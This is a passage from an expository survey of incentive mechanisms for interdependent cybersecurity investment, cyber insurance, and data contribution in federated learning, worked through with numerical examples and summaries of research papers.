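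These models assume that a payer doesn't pass the report on, and that how much a firm values the report doesn't depend on which other firms have it. The second assumption is doubtful, because an attacker who breaks into one firm can often use that access to reach others.

### When one firm's risk depends on another's protection

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. Screening costs 95 and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of an explosion from a bag it checked in itself. It also exposes the other airline to a 20% chance of one from a transferred bag.

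If the other airline screens, an airline that spends 95 on screening avoids an expected loss of 100, so screening is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline's total expected cost is 295 with screening and 280 without. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both airlines screen at a cost of 95 each and one in which neither screens at an expected cost of 280 each.

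The incentive to pay for security is weaker in computer networks than among airlines, because a bomb destroys one aircraft but an intruder in one computer may reach all the others. One of ten airlines at a hub would pay up to about 82 to screen even if none of the other nine did. With the same probabilities, the owner of one computer in a network of ten would pay only about 13 for protection.

In cases like these, it may be enough to convince each firm that the others will invest. But if screening cost 150, an airline would do better not to screen even if the other did. Both would still be better off if both screened than if neither did, since 150 is less than 280, but each would want to stop screening.

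### Three firms and a shared risk

Suppose each of three firms gains $2\sqrt{X}$ from the total security effort $X$, and each unit of effort costs 1 to the firm that makes it. A selfish firm adds effort until its own gain from one more unit, $1/\sqrt{X}$, falls to 1, so total effort is 1. But each unit benefits all three firms, so the socially optimal total satisfies $3/\sqrt{X} = 1$, which gives $X = 9$. If the firms share that effort equally, each gains 6, spends 3 and nets 3.

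Now suppose one firm leaves while the other two keep cooperating. The two choose the total effort that is best for them jointly, which is 4. The firm that left makes no effort, because a unit of effort would cost it 1 and bring it only about 0.5. It therefore nets $2\sqrt{4} = 4$, more than the 3 it netted by cooperating.

| | Total effort | Each cooperating firm nets | Each other firm nets | Total net benefit |
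|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 1 | – | 1.67 on average | 5 |
| Two cooperate | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All three cooperate | 9 | 3 | – | 9 |

The likely result is that two firms cooperate. Neither would gain by leaving, because total effort would fall to 1 and the firm that left would net at most 2. With three firms, this is close to the best outcome, with a total net benefit of 8 out of a possible 9. But the cooperating group stays at two however many firms there are. With ten firms, total effort would still be 4 when the optimum is 100, and the total net benefit would be 36 instead of 100.

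### Prices that no firm can set for itself

A regulator who wanted total effort of 9 would need to know each firm's costs and benefits. The *externality mechanism* finds the optimum without requiring firms to report them. Hurwicz devised it in 1979, and Sharma and Teneketzis extended it to networks in *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012). They accepted Nash equilibrium partly because VCG doesn't guarantee a balanced budget. Naghizadeh and Liu adapted the mechanism to security in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013), and Alkarmi and colleagues later adapted it to training data.

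Imagine the firms in a ring. Firm $i$ sends the regulator two lists, $x_i$ and $\pi_i$. The first proposes an effort level for every firm, including itself, and the second proposes a price for each firm's effort. The regulator averages the effort proposals to get the levels $\hat{x}$ that the firms must carry out, and charges firm $i$ the tax

$$t_i = (\pi_{i+1}-\pi_{i+2})\cdot\hat{x} \;+\; \pi_i\cdot(x_i-x_{i+1})^2 \;-\; \pi_{i+1}\cdot(x_{i+1}-x_{i+2})^2$$

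where the squares apply to each entry of a list separately, and a negative tax is a reward. The difference $\pi_{i+1}-\pi_{i+2}$ is firm $i$'s *personalised price* list. It comes from the next two firms in the ring, so firm $i$ can't influence it. The second term penalises firm $i$ for disagreeing with its neighbour about effort. The third hands it the neighbour's corresponding penalty, which makes the taxes sum to zero whatever messages the firms send.

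Every Nash equilibrium of this mechanism is socially optimal. A firm can avoid its penalty by setting its proposed prices to zero, so no firm pays a penalty in equilibrium. With its proposed prices at zero, a firm could also move the average to any effort levels it liked and pay only its personalised prices for them. No firm gains from doing this in equilibrium, so the current levels must already be the best ones for every firm at its personalised prices. Those prices sum to zero across the firms, so these levels also maximise the total net benefit.

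In the three-firm example, each firm pays ⅓ for every unit of total effort and gets back the cost of its own effort. Each firm then wants total effort to be 9, where $1/\sqrt{X} = 1/3$. At that total, a firm's tax is 3 minus its own effort. If one firm does all the work, the others pay it 3 each, and every firm still nets 3.

The mechanism works only if the regulator can check that firms make the agreed effort. It also isn't strategy-proof. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how the firms would reach the equilibrium. Presumably the firms would have to keep exchanging proposals until none wanted to change its own.

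### Paying firms to stay

The *pivotal mechanism* applies the VCG payment to this problem. Since a firm can leave and still benefit from the others' security, its tax is

$$t_i = \big(\text{others' net benefit if } i \text{ leaves}\big) - \big(\text{others' net benefit at the optimum}\big)$$

If one of the three firms leaves, the other two net 2 each, or 4 together. If it stays, they net 6 together before taxes. Its tax is therefore 4 − 6 = −2, so the mechanism pays it 2. Each firm ends up with 5 and prefers to stay, but someone outside the group has to provide the total of 6 paid to the firms. The externality mechanism needs no outside money but leaves each firm with 3, which is less than it could get by leaving.

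### What firms' freedom to leave rules out

No other system of taxes would solve the problem in this example. Each firm will stay only if it nets at least 4, so the three need at least 12 in total, but they can produce at most 9. Any arrangement that keeps them all at the optimum therefore needs at least 3 from outside.

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove that no tax-based mechanism can guarantee, for every pattern of shared risk, both socially optimal effort and voluntary participation by every firm without outside money. Security is non-excludable in their model, so a firm that leaves still benefits from the effort of the others, who continue to do what is best for them as a group. Unlike Green and Laffont's result, this one holds even if everyone knows every firm's costs and benefits.

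One proof uses a hub whose security protects all its customers. If there are nine customers and risk falls exponentially with effort, only the hub should invest. To stay in the scheme, it needs compensation of about 1.4 times the cost of a unit of effort. The nine customers together would pay at most 0.1 times that cost, because each knows that if it left, the hub would still protect itself almost as well for the other eight.

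The second proof concerns networks that are roughly as secure as their least protected member. A parameter $\rho$ sets how closely the model follows the weakest member, and the three goals conflict only if there are more than $e^{\rho}\,2^{1-\rho}$ firms. That limit is 9 firms when $\rho$ is 5 and 43 when it is 10. If security depends on the weakest member, a firm that neglects its own protection suffers for it, so it has less to gain from leaving.

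(The 2013 paper also gives an example of a firm that does better outside the externality mechanism, but the numbers work only if effort can be negative. The 2015 proofs don't rely on it.)

All three goals are also compatible in some networks where each firm's risk depends more on the others' effort than on its own. Each firm then invests more in return for the others doing the same. This works if a firm that left would have to invest heavily to protect itself. But the same network may have another equilibrium in which the others keep investing and the firm that left does nothing. In that case, the mechanisms fail.

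The remaining firms would therefore like to threaten to stop cooperating if anyone leaves. In the three-firm example, the leaver would then get at most 2, so everyone would stay. The threat isn't very believable if the firms meet only once, because the remaining two are better off cooperating. Naghizadeh and Liu expect it to work better when firms deal with each other repeatedly. *A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents*, by Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues, also uses repetition, but to check what firms report, since each firm's state is correlated with the others' over time. Its mechanism is socially optimal, budget-balanced and individually rational, in contrast to the single-period results.

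### Insurance as a reward for effort

An insurer could reward effort on security by charging safer firms less. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer normally pays for its own clients' losses, whoever caused them. It therefore has no reason to reward a client for protecting firms that other companies insure. A single insurer that covered everyone would have a reason to do so.

Insurance can also make clients less careful. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018) study *pre-screening*, in which an insurer assesses each client's security before setting the price. The client pays a base premium minus a discount based on the assessment, and the insurer covers a share of its losses. Better assessments allow the insurer to reward effort more accurately. But even with a perfect assessment, a firm whose risk doesn't depend on other firms' security makes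 no more effort with insurance than without. Part of its reason for investing in security was to make its losses more predictable, and insurance already does that.

When two firms affect each other's risk, insurance can increase their effort on security. The insurer requires both firms to do more, and each is willing to pay for the assurance that the other will. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment. It can be profitable even if both firms are risk-neutral and so would not buy ordinary insurance.

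If the example had only two firms, each would net 1.5 on average by acting alone and 2 by cooperating, so the insurer could charge each up to 0.5 to arrange the cooperation. With three firms, the insurer couldn't profit this way. A firm that turned down the policy while the other two kept theirs would net 4, so the insurer would have to pay firms to sign up. It could say that it will insure either all three or none, but after one refusal it would still want to sell to the other two. Khalili and colleagues mainly analyze two firms, so their work doesn't show that selling commitment would work for a whole industry.

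The survey *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) finds that in most papers insurance gives firms no added incentive to protect themselves, and that some firms buy it instead of investing in security. According to Khalili and colleagues, the models in which insurance does improve security typically assume that insurance is compulsory and that the insurer maximises social welfare rather than profit.

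### What insurers reward in practice

Insurers seem to consider how well clients protect themselves. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that policies increasingly include prevention requirements. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) points out that insurers can reduce the premium on a traditional policy only when they first write or renew it. A firm that improves its security in February may have to wait until the following January for a lower premium. The institute suggests selling insurance together with security services, which could give customers a discount as soon as they adopt a better practice.

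There is less evidence on how much prices depend on security. *UK cyber insurance premiums soar as identity controls tighten* (MacAndrew, 2025) reports a survey by Delinea, which found that insurers increasingly base terms and prices on how firms protect logins and manage access. Delinea sells products for that purpose. The figures also may not describe Britain well, because Delinea told *Assured Reacts 25.11.2025* (Assured Intelligence, 2025) that it had surveyed both British and American leaders but did not provide a breakdown.

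Competition also affects prices. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that insurers were offering more cover for less money overall, although the insurers said they still turned down clients when the price was too low for the risk. Cheaper insurance leaves less room for discounts, and a firm that finds one insurer's requirements too strict can probably find another more easily.

The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, says the evidence suggests that insurers influence their clients' security. It cites a study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that clients reported fell within their policies. That figure is good evidence that policies cover what clients expect, but it doesn't measure whether those clients became harder to attack.

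Even an insurer that priced each client's own risk perfectly would not solve the three-firm problem. Each firm would still weigh the cost of its effort only against the reduction in its own losses, so total effort would be 1, not 9. Security requirements that protect a client also help its neighbours, but the insurer has no reason to require more than the client's own claims justify.

### Mandates, subsidies and refusing to connect

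A law could require each of the three firms to make 3 units of effort. They would all be better off than if each acted alone, but the regulator would have to know that 3 is the right number. The regulator could instead make the externality mechanism compulsory and use it to find the number. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that a government could require firms that want to do business with it to participate.

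A fine for leaving would also work. In the three-firm example, any fine above 1 is enough, because a firm gains only 1 by leaving. Kunreuther and Heal calculate a similar tax on firms that don't invest. If the tax works, no firm pays it, because they all invest. With ten airlines and a screening cost of 95, a tax of about 13 makes screening worthwhile even for an airline that expects no other airline to screen. For ten networked computers, the tax would have to be about 82.

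A subsidy of the same size has the same effect on firms' choices, but the government has to pay it to every firm that invests. In the three-firm example, keeping all three at the optimum takes a subsidy of at least 3, while bringing in the third firm raises the total net benefit by only 1. The firms receive the subsidy, so the money isn't lost, but a government might reasonably prefer to spend it elsewhere.

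Firms can also act without a government if they can cut off those that don't contribute. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. This makes part of the benefit excludable. If a firm that left the group of three got nothing from the others' effort, it would make 1 unit of effort, gain 2 and net 1, so it would rather cooperate and net 3. But refusing to connect also hurts the members. An airline that turns away transferred bags loses the passengers who come with them, and a company may not be able to replace a supplier whose security is poor.

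## Why participants in federated learning hold back data, and how access to the model can change that

Participants in federated learning can free-ride on each other's data, much as firms free-ride on each other's security. A server can respond by withholding the model from those that contribute too little, or by giving them a less accurate version.

### Cheap data and expensive data

In the contribution game, participant $i$ supplies $m_i$ units of data at a cost of $c_i$ each. Everyone then receives a model trained on the total, so $i$ nets

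$$a\Big(\sum_j m_j\Big) - c_i m_i$$

where $a(s)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $s$ units. As in the earlier three-participant example, let $a(s) = 1 - 1/(s+1)$, so that each extra unit helps less than the one before. Suppose a unit of data costs one hospital 0.01 and another 0.04.

A hospital training alone with $s$ units of data gains about $1/(s+1)^2$ in accuracy from one more unit. It stops adding data when the next unit would cost more than that gain. The low-cost hospital stops at 9 units, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a net benefit of 0.81. The high-cost hospital stops at 4 units, with an accuracy of 0.80 and a net benefit of 0.64.

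If the hospitals pool their data, the high-cost hospital has no reason to add any once the total reaches 4, but the low-cost hospital keeps adding data until the total reaches 9. In the only Nash equilibrium, the low-cost hospital therefore supplies all 9 units and the high-cost hospital supplies none. The high-cost hospital nets 0.90, which is more than the low-cost hospital nets, and the model is no better than the one the low-cost hospital would have trained alone.

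Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* the general result that, however many participants there are, together they collect only as much data as the one with the cheapest data would have collected alone. With 100 hospitals that all have a cost of 0.01, the total is still 9 units rather than the socially optimal 99, so the model is wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%.

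Some tasks are too expensive for anyone to attempt alone. Suppose a model is useless until its accuracy passes 0.70, and is then worth only the excess over 0.70. If the two hospitals have costs of 0.04 and 0.05 per unit of data, neither would train a model alone. Pooling doesn't help, because only one of them would ever supply data. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that open sharing can't make such a task worthwhile, but there is an exception when costs are identical. If both hospitals had a cost of 0.04, each could supply 2 units and net 0.02, and neither would gain by changing its contribution. This equilibrium disappears as soon as one hospital's costs are slightly higher than the other's.

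### Participants who need a target accuracy

A hospital may care only whether a model is good enough to use. In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) study participants who each need a certain accuracy on their own data and want to contribute as little data as possible. They call a plan for these contributions a stable equilibrium if everyone reaches their target and nobody could contribute less and still reach it. A plan is envy-free if nobody could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still reach their own target.

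An envy-free plan always exists, because everyone can supply the same amount, but a stable plan may not. Suppose a record from hospital A is enough for A and B to reach their targets, a record from B is enough for B and C, and a record from C is enough for C and A. If only A supplies a record, C misses its target and has to supply one too. C's record also covers A, so A stops. Now B misses its target and supplies a record, which lets C stop, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Blum and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if participants can vary their contributions smoothly, their own data always help them by at least some minimum amount, and there is a limit to how much other participants' data can help them.

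Even then, the best stable equilibrium can require far more data than necessary. For example, a large hospital and 100 clinics might each need the equivalent of one unit of their own data. A unit from the hospital is worth a tenth of a unit to each clinic, and a unit from any clinic is worth a tenth of a unit to the hospital. Everyone's needs could be met with the least data if the hospital supplied 10 units, but it needs only 1, so it won't supply 10. In equilibrium, each clinic supplies its own unit, for a total of 100, and the hospital supplies nothing because the clinics' data more than cover its needs. Blum and colleagues show that this gap can grow with the square root of the number of participants.

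They also simulated four participants to test how much one could hold back. Each had 1,600 training images of handwritten characters and wanted 70% accuracy, and two had harder data than the others. Under federated averaging, a participant that used only a quarter of its images still reached the target by the tenth pass through the data in 94% of runs. None of the four could reach 70% alone with even half of its images, so that participant was relying on the others.

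The researchers compared this with a method that asks for more data in each round from participants who are still below their targets, and less from those who have reached them. Under this method, a participant that held back three-quarters of its data succeeded only 45% of the time. That makes holding back much riskier, although the method doesn't penalise anyone for it.

### Giving a better model to those who contribute more

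Karimireddy and colleagues instead make the accuracy of each participant's model depend on its contribution. Their rule, *accuracy shaping*, uses no money. The server knows each participant's cost and works out $m_i^*$, the amount that participant $i$ would collect alone. It then announces the accuracy it will give $i$ for each possible contribution:

$$A_i(m_i) = \begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

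A participant that contributes up to $m_i^*$ units of data gets a model trained only on its own data. It would have collected that much anyway, so it needs no further reward. Beyond $m_i^*$, each extra unit increases the model's accuracy by $\varepsilon$ more than the cost of collecting it, so the participant keeps contributing. At $m_i^{\max}$, the model is as accurate as one trained on everyone's data. The server has nothing better to offer, so the participant stops there.

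When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the low-cost hospital is promised an accuracy of 0.90 + 0.01 × ($m$ − 9) and the high-cost hospital 0.80 + 0.04 × ($m$ − 4). The hospitals stop adding data when both promised accuracies equal the accuracy of the pooled model, which happens when the low-cost hospital supplies 14.8 units and the high-cost hospital 7.9.

| | Low-cost hospital supplies | High-cost hospital supplies | Accuracy | Low-cost hospital nets | High-cost hospital nets |
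|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 9 | 4 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Open sharing | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy shaping | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Social optimum | 13.1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

No rule without payments can collect more than the 22.7 units that accuracy shaping collects. Each hospital can always train alone, so the low-cost hospital must net at least 0.81 and the high-cost hospital at least 0.64. Neither can receive a model better than the pooled one. If the pooled accuracy is $A$, the low-cost hospital will therefore supply at most $(A - 0.81)/0.01$ units and the high-cost hospital at most $(A - 0.64)/0.04$. Together they will supply at most $125A - 97$ units, and any total above 22.7 exceeds this maximum.

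The rule can also make the expensive task possible. With costs of 0.04 and 0.05 and a model that is useless below an accuracy of 0.70, the rule collects 5 units from one hospital and 4 from the other, for an accuracy of 0.90. However, it is still an equilibrium for both hospitals to supply nothing, because neither wants to be the only contributor. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could avoid this outcome by committing to supply some data itself.

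### What the server has to know

Accuracy shaping requires good information about costs. Suppose the high-cost hospital's true cost is 0.041 instead of 0.04. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that difference, each extra unit costs the hospital more than it gains in accuracy, so it supplies 3.9 units instead of 7.9. A larger margin protects against this and reduces the contribution only slightly. If the server offers 0.05 of accuracy per unit, the high-cost hospital supplies 7.1 units and nets about 0.67, a little more than it would alone.

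Participants also have a reason to lie about their costs. If the low-cost hospital could persuade the server that its cost was 0.04, it would supply 7.4 units and still receive the full model, for a net benefit of 0.86 instead of 0.81. Karimireddy and colleagues study a simple case where each participant's cost is either low or high and the server knows only the probabilities. The server asks for less data from participants who report high costs and gives them a worse model, so that those with low costs no longer gain by lying. Paying participants instead is also difficult when costs are private.

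The server must also be able to count the data and treat every unit as equally useful. In the basic model, participants send the server their data points, but in federated learning it receives only model updates and claimed amounts of data.

### Is it wasteful to degrade a model?

A server can threaten to give participants who contribute too little data a worse model than the one it has. Carrying out this threat seems wasteful, because sharing the better model would take almost no extra resources. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server never has to carry it out if it knows every participant's cost of contributing, because at equilibrium everyone contributes enough to receive the full model. When those costs are private, however, participants with high costs do receive a worse model.

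Accuracy shaping is wasteful in another way, even when costs are known. The two hospitals net 1.45 in total, the same as if they had never cooperated, because all the gains from cooperation go into collecting more data. Under open sharing, they net 1.71. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this loss because the people who use the model benefit, and their main example is a government that wants safer self-driving cars. In the hospital example, accuracy shaping raises accuracy by about 0.058 compared with open sharing and leaves the hospitals 0.26 worse off in total. The rule is therefore worthwhile if a given improvement in accuracy is worth at least 4.5 times as much to patients as to one hospital.

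Participants might also refuse to join. The rule is individually rational if the alternative is training alone, but with a tiny margin, joining leaves participants barely better off. A hospital that had to pay a lawyer to review the agreement would then do better on its own. A larger margin would leave participants with some of the gains, but they would collect less data.

Copying is harder to prevent. If the high-cost hospital could get the low-cost hospital's model from a friendly colleague, it could contribute nothing and net about 0.94 instead of 0.64. The server also can't easily withhold a good model during training, since standard federated averaging sends every participant the current version in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a server can weaken a model by adding noise or using only part of the data, but it would have to do this throughout training.

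The server's operator must also be willing to give a hospital a bad model when the rule requires it. Once the data are in, doing so gains the operator nothing and may harm patients. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the operator follows the rule. A contract or a series of joint projects might make that believable, but a public body would probably find it difficult to defend deliberately giving a hospital a worse diagnostic model.

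### When it matters whose data they are

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the assumption that all data are equally useful. In one test, they trained models on a fixed total number of handwriting samples from two people. The models did better on the first writer's characters as that writer's share of the samples increased.

In their game, each participant wants to keep the model's error rate on its own data below a limit $\varepsilon$ with a set level of confidence. Reaching that target is worth 1, and every participant has the means to reach it alone. The game may have no *pure* equilibrium, in which each participant chooses a definite amount of data instead of randomising. Procaccia and colleagues show this with three participants who each mostly see one kind of case and sometimes see a kind that one of the others needs.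 One sample from either source is enough to reach the target, so the participants cycle endlessly, like hospitals A, B and C.

Where equilibria exist, some require much more data than others. Suppose 98% of Alice's patients have condition A and 2% have condition B, while Bob's patients are the reverse. Both want to be 95% sure of an error rate of at most 1%, so the model has to learn both conditions. If Alice and Bob each supply one record, the two records cover both conditions 96% of the time. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs 149 records to be 95% sure of including a patient with condition B. Both arrangements are equilibria because neither Alice nor Bob can supply less and still meet the target.

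Alice and Bob could avoid the less efficient equilibrium by agreeing to supply one record each. In other cases, even the best equilibrium requires more records than full cooperation. Procaccia and colleagues construct an example in which Bob's records would greatly reduce the number Alice needs to supply, but Bob reaches his own target without any data and so never contributes. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as the permitted error rate $\varepsilon$ falls, but only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At 95% confidence and a permitted error rate of one in a million, the best equilibrium in their example requires only about 1.8 times as many records as cooperation.

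### Planning contributions and reimbursing them

A central planner could tell everyone how much to supply, but finding the plan that uses the least data is *NP-hard*, even with a single participant. This means that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Each record rules out some of the bad models that training might otherwise produce, and the planner needs enough records to rule out all of them. Procaccia and colleagues show that the planner's problem includes the set cover problem, which is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

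They get around this with a linear program. Take any two candidate models that differ too often on some participant's data. The sample should include at least one record on which they disagree, because that record will rule one of them out. If a record from participant $i$ does this with probability $d_i$, the chance that all the records fail is

$$\prod_i (1-d_i)^{m_i}$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which each $m_i$ is multiplied by a constant. The requirement that the chance of failure be small is therefore linear in the $m_i$, so a computer can quickly find the cheapest plan that meets it for every such pair.

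With $H$ candidate models and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the plan uses at most $1 + \log H / \log(1/\delta)$ times as many samples as the optimal plan. For 50 models and 95% confidence, that is about 2.3 times as many. In a test on handwritten characters, the plan used between 1.67 and 4.24 times as many samples as the best plan found by search. The higher ratios fit the guarantee only if the test required much less than 95% confidence. Using four times as much data as necessary could cancel out much of the saving from cooperation.

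The planner also needs to know what each participant's data look like, and participants may lie about that to supply less. Procaccia and colleagues remove this incentive by paying each participant exactly what its samples cost. A participant's net payoff is then 1 if the model reaches the participant's target and 0 if it doesn't, however much data it supplies. An honest report ensures that the plan meets that target, so the participant can't gain by lying, which makes the mechanism strategy-proof.

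This protects the planner only against lies about the data, because the mechanism assumes that costs are known. If the planner pays 0.005 per sample and a participant's true cost is 0.004, the participant makes a profit of 0.001 on every extra sample, so it may misdescribe its data to get the planner to ask for as many samples as possible. Even when the planner has the right costs, a participant loses nothing by exaggerating how much data it needs, since someone else pays for it.

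The money for reimbursements has to come from outside the group unless participants also pay a fee. A fixed fee doesn't affect anyone's incentive to report honestly, but the planner has to set it before knowing how much data the plan will require. If the fee is too low, it won't cover the payments, and if it is too high, some participants will prefer to train alone. This problem may be hard to avoid, because Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for two participants and under certain conditions on the planning algorithm, reimbursement plus a fixed amount is the only strategy-proof rule that bases payments on contributions.

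### Averaging rules that keep participants from leaving

Some participants leave because the shared model is worse for them than one they train alone, regardless of what their data cost. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Niu and Wei (2025) model the choice between joining and training alone, and find that participants with data of similar quality join as a group.

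*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) describes a method that lets participants change how much data they use during training. In each round, every participant uses a little more or less data, whichever would increase its own net benefit, and the server adjusts its averaging weights to match. Under the paper's assumptions, contributions settle at a Nash equilibrium while the model trains. If there are several equilibria, a small extra term that fades over time steers participants towards the one with the highest social welfare, without payments. The equilibrium may still be a poor one, though. In the example of the two hospitals, the low-cost hospital would supply nearly all the data, just as it does under open sharing.

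*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents FedUCA, a method that changes the averaging weights to keep participants from leaving. Each participant estimates how accurate the shared model would be on its own data if its update had more or less weight. It sends the server a curve, described by three numbers, that summarises these estimates, along with the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many participants as possible.

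The researchers tested FedUCA on three sets of images, with simulated participants who had different mixtures of classes. For the comparison methods, a participant rejected the shared model and sent no update whenever its own model was more accurate on its validation data. FedProx is designed to cope with differences between participants' data, IncFL favours participants who gain from the shared model, and AAggFF-S adjusts the weights from round to round. The table gives accuracy, with the average participation rate in brackets, for the more uneven of two ways of dividing the data:

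| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 16.6% (11%) | 53.3% (5%) | 4.1% (2%) |
| FedProx | 17.4% (11%) | 54.7% (5%) | 6.4% (2%) |
| AAggFF-S | 16.1% (1%) | 52.8% (5%) | 5.6% (2%) |
| IncFL | 32.4% (10%) | 37.1% (35%) | 4.2% (2%) |
| Federated averaging after five compulsory rounds | 47.7% | 77.6% | 33.5% |
| FedUCA | 66.9% (53%) | 83.2% (53%) | 42.5% (54%) |

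Ordinary federated averaging collapses because the first shared model is an average of very different models and works badly for most participants. They reject it, the server receives fewer updates, and the next model is worse. Compulsory participation in the first five rounds prevents much of this collapse. On CIFAR-10, it accounts for about 60% of the difference between federated averaging and FedUCA. On CIFAR-100, with the data divided more evenly, FedUCA outperformed this fix by only 1.2 percentage points. Organisations may not agree to compulsory rounds, but five seem a fairly small demand to put in a contract.

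The comparison also favours FedUCA because its participants decide whether to stay based on their estimated curves, which are slightly optimistic. When Yashwanth and colleagues had them judge the actual shared model on CIFAR-10 instead, participation fell from 53% to 40% and accuracy fell to 58%. That accuracy is still about 10 points higher than that of federated averaging with compulsory rounds.

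The explanation for FedUCA's success is less convincing than the results. The server prepares several sets of weights and mixes them in random proportions, which Yashwanth and colleagues argue creates a surplus that keeps more participants satisfied. Using five sets instead of one raised participation on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 53%. But each participant ends up with a single average weight, and the server could have chosen those averages directly. The improvement may come from the safety margin that mixing builds into the calculation, and if so, a simpler method could achieve it.

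FedUCA doesn't address free-riding. Participants in the experiments have no data costs, and the server sends the shared model to everyone, including those who sent no update. FedUCA also assumes that participants report their curves and minimum accuracies truthfully. A participant that wanted more influence over the model could claim to need a higher accuracy than it does, and the server could not check.

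## Buying training data from owners whose costs are private

Access to a better model is a poor reward for people who have little use for it, such as phone owners whose data could improve a company's product. The company can pay them instead, but it doesn't know what taking part costs each of them in computing, data collection or lost privacy. If it offers a price high enough to attract everyone, it overpays most of them, but if it offers a low price, owners with high costs won't take part. The company can instead run an auction or offer owners a choice of contracts.

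### A reverse auction with four owners

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by asking for less money. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this the most common type of auction in the field. Suppose a server wants data from two of four owners, and can tell in advance what each owner's data are worth to it. Each owner names a price, and the server scores each offer by subtracting the price from the value. If all four ask for exactly what taking part costs them, the result is:

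| Owner | Value to the server | Cost and asking price | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 40 | – |
| D | 60 | 35 | 25 | – |

A and B win. Each receives the highest price at which it would still have won, the price that would bring its score down to C's 40. A gains 20 and B gains 10. As in Ana's auction, neither could have raised its price by bidding differently.

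If the server paid winners what they asked for, A would want to ask for just under 60, but it would have to guess C's score to find that number. If it guessed wrong and asked for 62, its score would drop to 38 and C would take its place. A's data are worth 60 more than they cost and C's are worth only 40 more, so the wrong guess would waste 20.

In *FMore*, an early auction for federated learning (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), owners bid a price together with the data, computing power and bandwidth they would supply. The server chose the highest-scoring bids and, for simplicity, paid the winners what they had bid, so owners add a markup to their costs. Suppose four owners of equally good data compete for one contract, and their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Under the paper's formula, an owner with a cost of 20 asks for 40. The owner with the lowest cost still wins, because everyone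 uses the same formula, and the server pays 40 on average, the same as if it paid the winner the second-lowest bid. But this depends on every owner knowing how the others' costs are distributed and calculating the right markup.

Zeng and colleagues also say that owners can't gain by misstating the quality of what they offer, but their proof covers only owners who understate it. An owner who overstated it would get a higher score, and they rule out overstatement by assuming that owners deliver what they promise.

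In a test with 31 machines acting as owners, the model reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in 8 rounds when the auction chose the owners and about 17 when they were chosen at random. Most of this improvement probably came from picking owners with more to contribute, which the server could have done under another payment rule.

### Keeping the payments within a budget

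A and B have total costs of 70, but the truthful auction pays them 100, so a server with a budget of 90 couldn't afford it.

The overspending can be much worse. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) gives an example in which one seller's cost equals the buyer's whole budget and the other sellers' costs are small. With a budget of 100 and ten sellers, a buyer using VCG buys from the nine low-cost sellers and pays each 100, for a total of 900.

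Singer's alternative is *budget-feasible*, meaning total payments never exceed the budget. When all the data are equally valuable, the server finds the largest $k$ such that the $k$ cheapest owners each ask for at most $1/k$ of the budget. It pays each of them the lower of that share and the next-cheapest owner's asking price. This is much like the rule for splitting the cost of a vulnerability report, with a buyer's budget in place of a seller's price.

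When the data differ in value, the server ranks owners by price per unit of value. B asks for 0.375 per unit, A for 0.40, C for 0.56 and D for 0.58. Paying A's rate for the 180 units from A and B would cost 72, within the budget of 90. Paying C's rate for the 270 units from A, B and C would cost 150, so the server buys only from A and B. It pays 90 ÷ 180 = 0.50 per unit, which is 50 for A and 40 for B. If A had asked for more than 50, buying all 180 units at its rate would have exceeded the budget, and the server would not have bought from A.

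A server that knew everyone's costs would have bought from A and C for exactly 90 and received 190 units of value instead of 180. Singer proves that when all the data are equally valuable, a server using the rule buys at least half as much as one that knows everyone's costs, and that no truthful rule within the budget can guarantee more than half.

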